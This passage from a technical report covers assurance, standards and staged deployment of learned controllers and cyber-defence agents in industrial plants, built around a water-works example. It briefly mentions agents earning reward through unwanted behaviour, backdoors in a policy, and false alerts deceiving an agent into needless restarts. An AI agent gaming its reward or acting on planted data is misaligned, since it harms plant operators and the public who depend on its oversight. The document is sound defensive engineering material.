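| 3 | Examples of application | Comments on the committee draft closed in April 2026 |

The registration date for Part 1 comes from Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*. Information on the German project comes from DIN, Germany's standards body, and the stage of Part 3 comes from *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a listing by ISS, the Serbian standards institute. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. The new edition of IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the requirements it needs for class II. Until both are available, an owner who wants a learned component inside a safety function has to agree with an assessor, case by case, on what evidence is needed. An owner who keeps the agent outside the safety function, at level C or D, doesn't have to wait for these documents.

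### Security zones and an agent that crosses them

The safety standards leave most security requirements to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. An owner first divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. The permitted connections between zones are called conduits. Safety equipment should have its own zone, separated from the rest.

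The owner then chooses a target security level for each zone, according to the attacker it has to withstand.

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and skills specific to control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and high motivation |

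These definitions assume that specialist skill is scarce. Booz Allen's tests suggest that AI can now supply it, so an attacker with few resources may have abilities that the definitions place at level 3. A water works that chose level 2 because no skilled group seemed interested in attacking it should review that decision.

A defending agent has to work across zones. Le and Stadler's agent can reset every supervisory machine and both tank processes. If it uses one administrator account for all of them, an intruder who takes over the agent's computer can also reset them all and cross the protected boundaries between zones.

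IEC 62443 sets requirements for software accounts as well as people. From level 2, the control system must identify and authenticate software processes, and from level 3 it must identify each one uniquely. Accounts should have only the permissions they need. For the water works, this suggests the following arrangement:

- The agent's computer has its own zone, with a target level at least as high as that of any zone it can command.
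- Each zone gives the agent a separate account. The one for the PLC can request a restart but cannot load a program or change the setpoint.
- A small separate service holds the passwords for disruptive actions and uses them only after the shield has approved the request.
- The agent has no account in the safety trip's zone.

At level 4, the standard also requires that the system be able to require two people's approval for actions with serious consequences. Its guidance exempts actions needed immediately to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown. Restarting the tank's PLC could fall under either the rule or the exemption, depending on the water level and what the intruder is doing, so the owner has to decide in advance when a restart needs two approvals.

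The IEC 62443 series also requires that security measures, including automated defences, not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it. These functions include the operators' ability to see and control the process and the protection provided by the safety system. The shield's rule that one display must always work therefore also helps meet this requirement.

The series offers less protection against deception. If false alerts cause the agent to restart a healthy PLC, it logs in with its own valid account and takes a permitted action, so every authentication check passes. Independent measurements and limits on restarts have to provide the missing protection.

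### Baseline security for the AI itself

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published baseline security requirements for AI that cover the model and its training data. It first published them as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and has since issued them as a European Standard, EN 304 223. The 13 principles cover the system from design to disposal. They include assessing threats such as data poisoning, keeping track of models and data, securing the supply chain, testing before release, and monitoring behaviour in service.

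Several provisions fit a defending agent well. Developers should give an AI system only the permissions it needs in other systems, and should treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. A retrained policy would count as a major update for most purposes.

EN 304 223 is voluntary and applies to AI in general. It doesn't cover what happens to a physical process when an AI system makes a mistake. A supplier could document the training data, protect the model file and test the model against known attacks, and still deliver an agent that restarts the PLC at 2.0 metres.

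### The EU AI Act may separate the controller from the defender

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends mainly on whether it counts as a "safety component".

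Under Article 3, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A learned controller that can overflow the tank or cut off the town's water seems to meet the second condition.

Recital 55, in the Act's introductory text, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. The water supply needs the controller that sets the inflow, so on this reading the controller might not be a safety component. A learned pressure monitor would then face stricter rules than a learned inflow controller.

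A recital helps interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and the second alternative in Article 3 is broad. A careful owner would therefore treat the controller as high-risk unless official guidance clearly excludes it. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

Recital 55 excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the definition. A defending agent that only detects intruders and resets compromised machines fits this description, even though a reset it triggers can empty the tank just as a controller's mistake can. The exclusion no longer clearly applies if the supplier also sells the agent as a way to restart pumps after ordinary faults or to keep the water level safe.

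Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. They must also achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data and deceptive inputs. For critical infrastructure, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself. A waterworks that builds a controller for its own use also counts as a provider. Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

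The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these duties. For example, it does not specify an acceptable overflow rate or whether 299 clean test episodes are enough. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such detail.

Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, mainly because the standards were late. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, it proposed 2 August 2028 at the latest. Only an amending regulation can change the dates, so owners should check the Act's consolidated text before they plan around the later ones.

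### Two more EU laws cover operators and products

The NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) regulates organisations in important sectors, including energy, drinking water and waste water. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put it into national law. It generally covers medium-sized and large organisations, so a small town's waterworks may be exempt unless national authorities have designated it as critical.

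NIS2 requires risk management, incident handling, access control, supply-chain security and plans to keep services running. Senior management must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. The table of actions the defending agent may take alone is one of these measures, so management should approve it. After a significant incident, the operator has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. This duty applies even if the agent removes the intruder within minutes, and the agent's logs must be detailed enough to show what it did.

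The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies to products with digital elements, including software, that a manufacturer sells in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The main requirements, on secure design and updates during a support period, apply from 11 December 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act may set stricter requirements for the defending agent than for the learned controller. It lists intrusion detection and prevention systems among the important products that an outside body must assess. A commercial defending agent probably belongs in that category if its core function is responding to intrusions. The learned controller may qualify for self-assessment under both laws. An agent that a utility builds purely for its own network is not on the market, so the Act does not cover it.

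Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities through security updates, but the law leaves open how to do this when an input reliably makes a policy choose the wrong action. The fix may be to retrain the policy, which can introduce new mistakes. A manufacturer can meet the duty more safely by tightening the shield first, then testing a new policy without rushing.

### Rules for the American grid and for nuclear plants

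In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards for the high-voltage power system. These become mandatory once federal regulators approve them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day. They do not cover water systems. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to computer systems, but it sets no comparable technical rules.

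NERC CIP has no separate rules for learned agents, so the existing categories apply. A device counts as a cyber asset of the power system if its loss or misuse would harm the system within 15 minutes. Redundancy is not considered, so an owner cannot exclude a learned generator controller on the grounds that a fallback would take over. A defending agent that controls or monitors access to such equipment would probably count as an access control or monitoring system, which has its own requirements.

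Change control is the least settled point. CIP-010 requires owners of more important systems to keep a record of installed software and authorise changes to it, but it doesn't specify whether an agent's weights count as software. A new policy file can completely change the agent's behaviour while the program that runs it stays the same. Owners who record and authorise every retrained policy don't have to decide whether the weights count, and they can consult the record if the agent starts to behave oddly.

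Federal regulators approved a further standard, CIP-015, in 2025. It requires owners to monitor traffic inside the protected network as well as at its boundary, and it phases in from 2028. This monitoring will produce the kind of data a defending agent needs, but owners can comply with monitoring and human analysts alone, without letting software respond.

Nuclear regulators have so far offered principles for using AI. In September 2024, the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear applications. It advises developers to build on existing safety and security engineering, consider how people will work with the system, and manage the AI throughout its life. Scrutiny should reflect both the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy. The paper creates no new requirements and does not approve any design, so an operator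 still needs to satisfy the national regulator under the existing licence.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding? | What it asks | What it leaves open for learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless law, contract or a regulator requires it | A controlled life cycle and evidence for each safety function | How to show the integrity of a trained network; the final wording on AI classes |
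| IEC 61511 | As above | Suitable safety systems for process plants, and limits on claims for ordinary control | Any specific method for learned controllers |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Nothing compulsory; offers classes, usage levels and design patterns | Firm acceptance limits |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | No; still a draft in October 2026 | Requirements, guidance and examples for AI and functional safety | Its final content, on which class II depends |
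| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless law, contract or a regulator requires it | Zones, conduits, security levels and limited accounts | A correctly authenticated agent that acts on false data |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Security of AI from design to disposal | Physical harm from a wrong action |
| EU AI Act | Yes; check the date for high-risk duties | Risk management, documentation, oversight and robustness | Whether a process controller is a "safety component"; numerical limits |
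| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | Security measures, management approval and incident reports | How much authority to give an agent |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure products, vulnerability handling and updates | When a flaw in a policy is a vulnerability, and how to retrain safely |
| NERC CIP | Yes, for the high-voltage US grid | Access control, change control and monitoring | Whether new weights are a software change |
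| Joint nuclear regulators' paper | No | Existing engineering practice, with scrutiny matched to consequences and autonomy | What evidence a regulator will accept |

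## Assemble the assurance case and put the agent into service

None of these standards and laws specifies how much evidence is enough for a learned agent, so the plant's owner has to set out the whole argument for an assessor to check for weak points. The owner usually does this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. Once the case supports one level of authority, the owner can put the agent into service at that level and collect evidence for the next.

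### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "restarting the tank's PLC does not take the level below 1 metre". The argument divides this claim into smaller ones that can be checked against evidence. In this example, the smaller claims are that the shield allows a restart only if the level reading is at least 2.5 metres, that the reading is at most a minute old, that the restart takes at most five minutes, and that demand never exceeds 0.5. The evidence might be a check of the shield's code, a clock test, a set of timed restarts and several years of demand records.

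*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition of a safety case, which limits it to a particular use of the system in a particular environment. A safety case for one waterworks therefore doesn't cover another, even if both use the same agent.

A good case also records the doubts that would defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. Some contradict a claim, for example a log showing that the level once fell to 0.9 metres after a restart. Others weaken the evidence, as when a technician timed the restarts on a newer model of PLC. Still others concern the step from evidence to claim. Twenty quick restarts on a quiet afternoon may be weak evidence about a restart during an attack, when the network is busy.

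The 2.5-metre threshold has no margin, which is an easily missed defeater of the restart claim. It allows only for a minute-old reading and a five-minute restart. If the restart takes 30 seconds longer, the level can fall to 0.875 metres. The engineers have to show that this never happens or raise the threshold.

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they tend to collect evidence in its favor. Having an independent reviewer look for defeaters partly corrects for this.

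### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS is a method for building an assurance case while developing a machine-learning component. It has six stages, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. This report adds the water works examples in the table.

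| Stage | What the team produces | Example for the defending agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the agent | The agent must not drain a tank |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that engineers can build and test against | No PLC restart below 2.5 metres |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, and plans for training, internal tests and verification | Traffic from the emulated plant, including routine maintenance |
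| 4. Model learning | A reward function, a trained policy, a development log and internal test results | Several candidate agents, compared on water levels as well as reward |
| 5. Model verification | An independent team's results | Attacks that begin while a display is restarting |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | Timed restarts on the plant's own PLC |

Stage 1 is the same as in the original. In stage 2, the requirements for the agent overlap with those for the whole system, because the agent's actions largely determine how the system behaves. Engineers also have to judge sequences of actions, since a second reset may be harmful even if the first was not.

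Stage 3 changes most because a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data by acting. A simulator and a training plan replace the datasets that the original method produces. AMLAS's criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same criteria to the simulator. It must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating conditions, and give the agent only the inputs it will have in service, so it must not show the agent which machines an intruder controls. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the agent.

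Verification has to check the agent's behaviour as well as its reward, because an agent can earn a high reward by doing things nobody wanted. For the same reason, the stage 6 log records the states that led up to each error.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

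| Test | Reached the destination | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 on any mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Independent test, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Independent test, 250 missions that start near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two requirements in the last test, so the process returned to stage 3 and the vehicle never reached deployment. Separate verification helped, because the vehicle had passed the developers' own test.

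Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. The 60.2 per cent rate comes from 1,000 missions, so its margin of error is about three percentage points and the true rate could be 57 per cent. The tests also compare the average time in unsafe zones with a limit that applies to every mission. The printed verification formula swaps the codes for arriving and colliding, and the printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for collisions. The results suggest that these two errors are in the paper, not the program, but an assessor should check every formula against the requirement it represents.

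### A compact case for the two-tank plant

This example uses the plant that Le and Stadler modelled, with two tanks that behave like the sample tank, and it uses the shield described earlier. The top claim is that this version of the defending agent may reset one supervisory machine or restart one tank's PLC at a time, under the shield's conditions, and that the plant is safer with the agent than without it.

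| Claim | Kind of evidence | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent's resets never leave the operators without a display | Model checking of the shield | Obtainable now, if the restart times are right |
| 2. A permitted restart never takes a tank below 1 metre | Calculation, timed restarts, demand records | The calculation works, with no margin; the timings are missing |
| 3. The agent cannot affect the safety trip | Inspection of the wiring, attempts to reach the trip from the agent's computer | Obtainable now |
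| 4. False data cannot cause more than one PLC restart an hour | Proof of the shield's counter | Obtainable now |
| 5. The policy in service is the one the team tested | Signature check | Obtainable now, while the key stays secret |
| 6. The agent stops nine in ten attacks of the tested kinds | Emulated attacks | Partial: 20 published episodes per attacker, scored by cost |
| 7. It stops nine in ten attacks by an intruder who adapts | Trained attackers and human testers | **Nothing yet** |
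| 8. It rarely resets healthy machines in the real plant | Months of shadow running | **Nothing yet** |
| 9. The policy contains no backdoor | No conclusive test exists | **Nothing yet**; claims 1 to 4 limit the damage |
| 10. The operators can take over if the agent fails | Drills at the plant | **Nothing yet** |

The claims about limiting harm depend mostly on the shield, which engineers can check completely, but there is much less evidence for the claims about benefit, which depend on the policy. An owner could reasonably start a trial of the agent based on this case. The case would not justify a weaker trip or fewer night staff, because both would rely on the agent stopping real intruders.

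Claim 2 also needs a recorded exception, because refusing a restart at 2.4 metres can be worse than allowing it if an intruder is holding the inlet shut. Until the engineers can reliably recognise that situation, the case should assign the decision to a named operator.

### The joint government guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partner agencies, including Australia's, published their guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary and has four principles:

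1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established method would do.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Embed oversight, safety and security in the AI and the systems around it.

Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment. Early tests use simple models, which are quick to rerun, and later tests use more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop. The agent should move to the production system for further testing only after enough testing elsewhere. CISA adds that virtual controllers can speed up the work when physical effects don't matter. Physical effects do matter for a tank, so someone still has to measure timing on a real PLC.

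CISA's guidance repeatedly cautions about active control without a human in the loop. Owners should set thresholds for returning the plant to conventional automation, but the guidance gives no values. The water works, for example, might switch from the learned controller to the fallback when the level leaves the 1.5 to 3.5 metre range, or when the shield has overridden the controller three times in an hour.

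The agencies prefer that the control network push data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the network. This works for an agent that only gives advice. But the guidance also lists autonomous defence at levels 4 and 5, and an agent there can't restart a PLC at level 1 without a connection into the control network. One solution is to run the defending agent inside the control network, train new versions outside it on exported data, and bring in each signed version as a controlled software change.

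Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs, with their times, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell whether the agent or an operator restarted the PLC. The defending agent's log should also contain its belief, the shield's decision and the action that followed.

The agencies acknowledge a "lack of OT-oriented AI standards" and say that current international standards are broadly aimed at office IT. They also leave open whether tools that explain AI decisions are good enough for OT. The owner therefore has to set the acceptance limits and defend them in the assurance case.

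### Introduce the agent in five stages

No standard sets the conditions in this table, and the periods are examples for the water works.

| Stage | What the agent does | Entry condition | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of records | Reads past traffic and water levels | The signed policy has passed its emulated tests | It detects every recorded exercise, and engineers can account for each restart it proposes |
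| Shadow running | Reads live data, but its proposals go only to a log | The one-way link, clocks and readings work | Three months without a harmful proposal, including a maintenance period |
| Advice | Shows proposals that operators may carry out | Operators have trained with it and can see the water level beside each proposal | Six months, with an explanation for every rejected proposal |
| Limited authority | Blocks remote log-ins alone and prepares resets for approval | The stop control and fallback have passed a drill | A year without a serious fault, and measured restart times |
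| Wider authority | Restarts a tank's PLC alone when the shield permits it | An independent assessor has accepted the updated case | None; the owner reviews the case every year |

Replaying recorded attacks tests the agent's detection better than its response. A recorded attack continues in the same way whatever the agent proposes, so the recording cannot show whether a reset would have worked. Shadow running has the same limit because the agent's proposals are not carried out. In both cases, the agent's particle filter must register that a proposed reset did not happen, as it must when the shield blocks one.

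Three months of shadow running without a harmful proposal show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent makes no more than about one a month. Shadow running can therefore find frequent mistakes, but the tank's risk budget allows only one excursion in ten years, so the shield has to block the rarer ones.

The advice stage also tests the operators. Suppose the agent proposes a needless restart once a month and a real intruder appears once a year. Then 12 of every 13 proposals are wrong, even if the agent detects every intruder. Operators who learn to reject its advice may also reject the correct proposal. CISA therefore tells owners to compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones. Unannounced exercises would show whether the operators still respond.

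### When to withdraw authority and what to verify again

A fault should cost the agent the authority that depended on the failed claim. The water works could use these triggers:

- If a PLC restart takes more than five minutes, the agent loses authority over restarts but can still block log-ins.
- If the level sensors disagree, the shield permits no restart without an operator.
- If the agent takes a harmful action, or the shield stops one, the agent returns to giving advice until engineers have explained the cause.
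- If the shield rejects many more proposals than it did in shadow running, engineers check whether the plant or its traffic has changed.
- If the policy file doesn't match its signature, the agent stops.

An intruder may try to set off one of these triggers to get the defending agent withdrawn. A fallback therefore has to take the agent's place, such as a fixed rule that blocks remote log-ins and an alarm that calls the operator.

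Changes to the agent or the plant can also undo parts of the case.

| Change | What to verify again | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Emulated attacks, calculated failure rate, replay, a period of shadow running; then sign the new file | The shield's proof and the timed restarts |
| New PLC or firmware | Restart time, what the valve does when the PLC stops, the traffic model | The trip's separation, after an inspection |
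| New machine on the network | Traffic model, policy inputs, the shield's list of machines, emulated attacks | The calculation of water levels |
| Higher demand | Water-level calculations, the shield's thresholds, the learned controller's proof | The traffic model, if operators work as before |
| New method of attack | Attacker model and emulated attacks | The shield's limits on the agent's own actions |

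A plant change can leave one proof intact and invalidate another. Suppose a new housing estate raises the highest demand from 0.5 to 0.6. The one-neuron controller's proof still holds, because its margin covers this demand. But the tank can now lose 0.3 metres a minute, which adds up to 1.8 metres over a minute-old reading and a five-minute restart, so the restart threshold has to rise to 2.8 metres. At a steady demand of 0.6, the controller holds the level at 2.0 metres, which is below the new threshold, so the shield would block every restart.

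CISA recommends refining models continuously with new data. That is sensible for a program that predicts when a pump will wear out, but every update to a policy that acts creates a new agent, and the old test results may no longer apply.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem because they retrained their controller every day and could not repeat a three-month trial each time. They relied partly on 59 limits on the controller's actions, which applied regardless of what the network had learned, and on safety checks in the building's own management system. They also tested whether the network's predictions changed sensibly when a setting changed. These tests exposed a network whose predictions did not take the controller's actions into account. The conventional controller had rarely varied some of the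 settings, so the network could predict energy use well without using them.

The plant changed during the trials too. Temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when technicians recalibrated them. Dirt gradually made the chillers less efficient until someone cleaned them. At the water works, a recalibrated level sensor should prompt a check of the shield even if the policy stays the same.

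### A chemical plant in Japan

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used a learned controller for more than four years to run part of a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant when the project began, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Conventional control had never handled this part of the column well, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

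Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the controller, describes an 18-month project that began in August 2020. The controller learned on a simulator, and engineers compared its behaviour with past records and live data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* adds that operators reviewed its recommendations for six months and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

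The existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed in place, fixed rules limited the controller's outputs, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control. In 2026, an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that the system was still in routine use and had caused no model-related problems.

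These accounts come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. Even four years without a problem would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is no higher than 0.75 problems a year. The manager said that the model was "never the only safety barrier", and the interlocks are stronger evidence of safety than the operating record.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* contains two details that would interest an assessor. A member of the plant's staff recalls that during the 35 days, operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. An operator who feels the need to ask may stop it too late. The account also says that a new version of the model entered service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, whereas the 2023 announcement stresses that the same model remained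 usable after modifications to the plant. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but neither account explains what engineers verified again.

### Cooling for data centres and buildings

In 2016, DeepMind and Google introduced a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling. Operators found that carrying out its advice took too much effort, and by August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that energy efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better after nine months.

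The system chose new settings every five minutes and had eight safeguards. For example, it discarded actions it had little confidence in, and the local control system checked every command from the cloud against its own limits. If the safety limits were breached, the plant switched to a neutral state, and operators could leave AI control at any time. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrow operating range for safety, accepting smaller savings as a result.

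*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, write that their own reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the data-centre one, which is some evidence that the earlier system also used reinforcement learning. The system's present status is unclear. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that Google's 2016 figure is still the best-known benchmark for such savings, and that published savings may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

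The later trials by Luo and colleagues offer better evidence of the savings. The learned and conventional controllers alternated daily for three months at each of two sites, a university and a mixed commercial building. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and met most of the comfort and equipment limits about as often as the conventional one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes these trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

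### The British defence demonstration

All these systems are learned controllers. The closest public example of a defending agent in industrial equipment comes from the British research programme that also built PrimAITE and PalisAIDE. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (February 2025) reported that the companies BMT and ADSP were working with the government's defence laboratory to deploy a team of learned agents on a realistic stand-in for the system that manages a Royal Navy ship's machinery. The agents built on Wilson and colleagues' work in the ship simulator IPMSRL.

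Funding ended in March 2025. That May, Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) called the result a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military control system. The announcement gives no duration, success rate or list of safeguards, so it offers little evidence for an assurance case beyond showing that a demonstration took place. It also doesn't report that the agents entered service on a ship.

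The programme's test method is more useful. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes how the company independently evaluated a different agent on a model of a military communication network. QinetiQ measured how well military tasks continued during attacks and how much the agent disrupted them when there was no attack. It found differences between the simulator and the more realistic environment. Its list of remaining work includes frameworks for accepting such agents into service.

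### Keep the ability to run the plant by hand

Every safeguard that returns control to people assumes that they can still do the job. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. At Yokkaichi, adjusting the process by hand every 15 minutes came to about 35,000 adjustments a year across all shifts. Operators who joined after 2022 may never have made one unless the plant arranges practice. Staff at both Yokkaichi and Google's data centres said they had learned new techniques from their controllers, but operators who have only watched a technique may still struggle to use it at night with an alarm sounding.

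In a SANS survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The figure comes from OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which argues that the ability to keep operating should be central to American policy on AI security. The survey recorded respondents' beliefs rather than drill results, and it doesn't show that AI caused the problem. A learned agent could make the problem worse by taking away the practice operators still get in manual control.

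If an operator sets the sample tank's inflow to 0.4 and leaves it there, demand can move the level by 0.05 metres a minute in either direction. Starting from 2.5 metres, the tank can reach a limit in 30 minutes. Someone has to check the level and correct the inflow at least every half hour, or 96 times in 48 hours, which one operator on call can't do. The water works needs enough trained people for several shifts, or a simple float valve that holds the level without a PLC.

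Switching the agent off on a regular schedule can both give operators practice and test the agent. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the conventional controller, which kept the conventional controller in use and gave a fair comparison. The water works could turn the learned controller off for one shift a month and have the operators run the tank by hand, with the safety trip active and an experienced colleague present. If they can't keep the level between 1 and 4 metres, the fallback in the assurance case has failed, and the agent should lose authority until they can.
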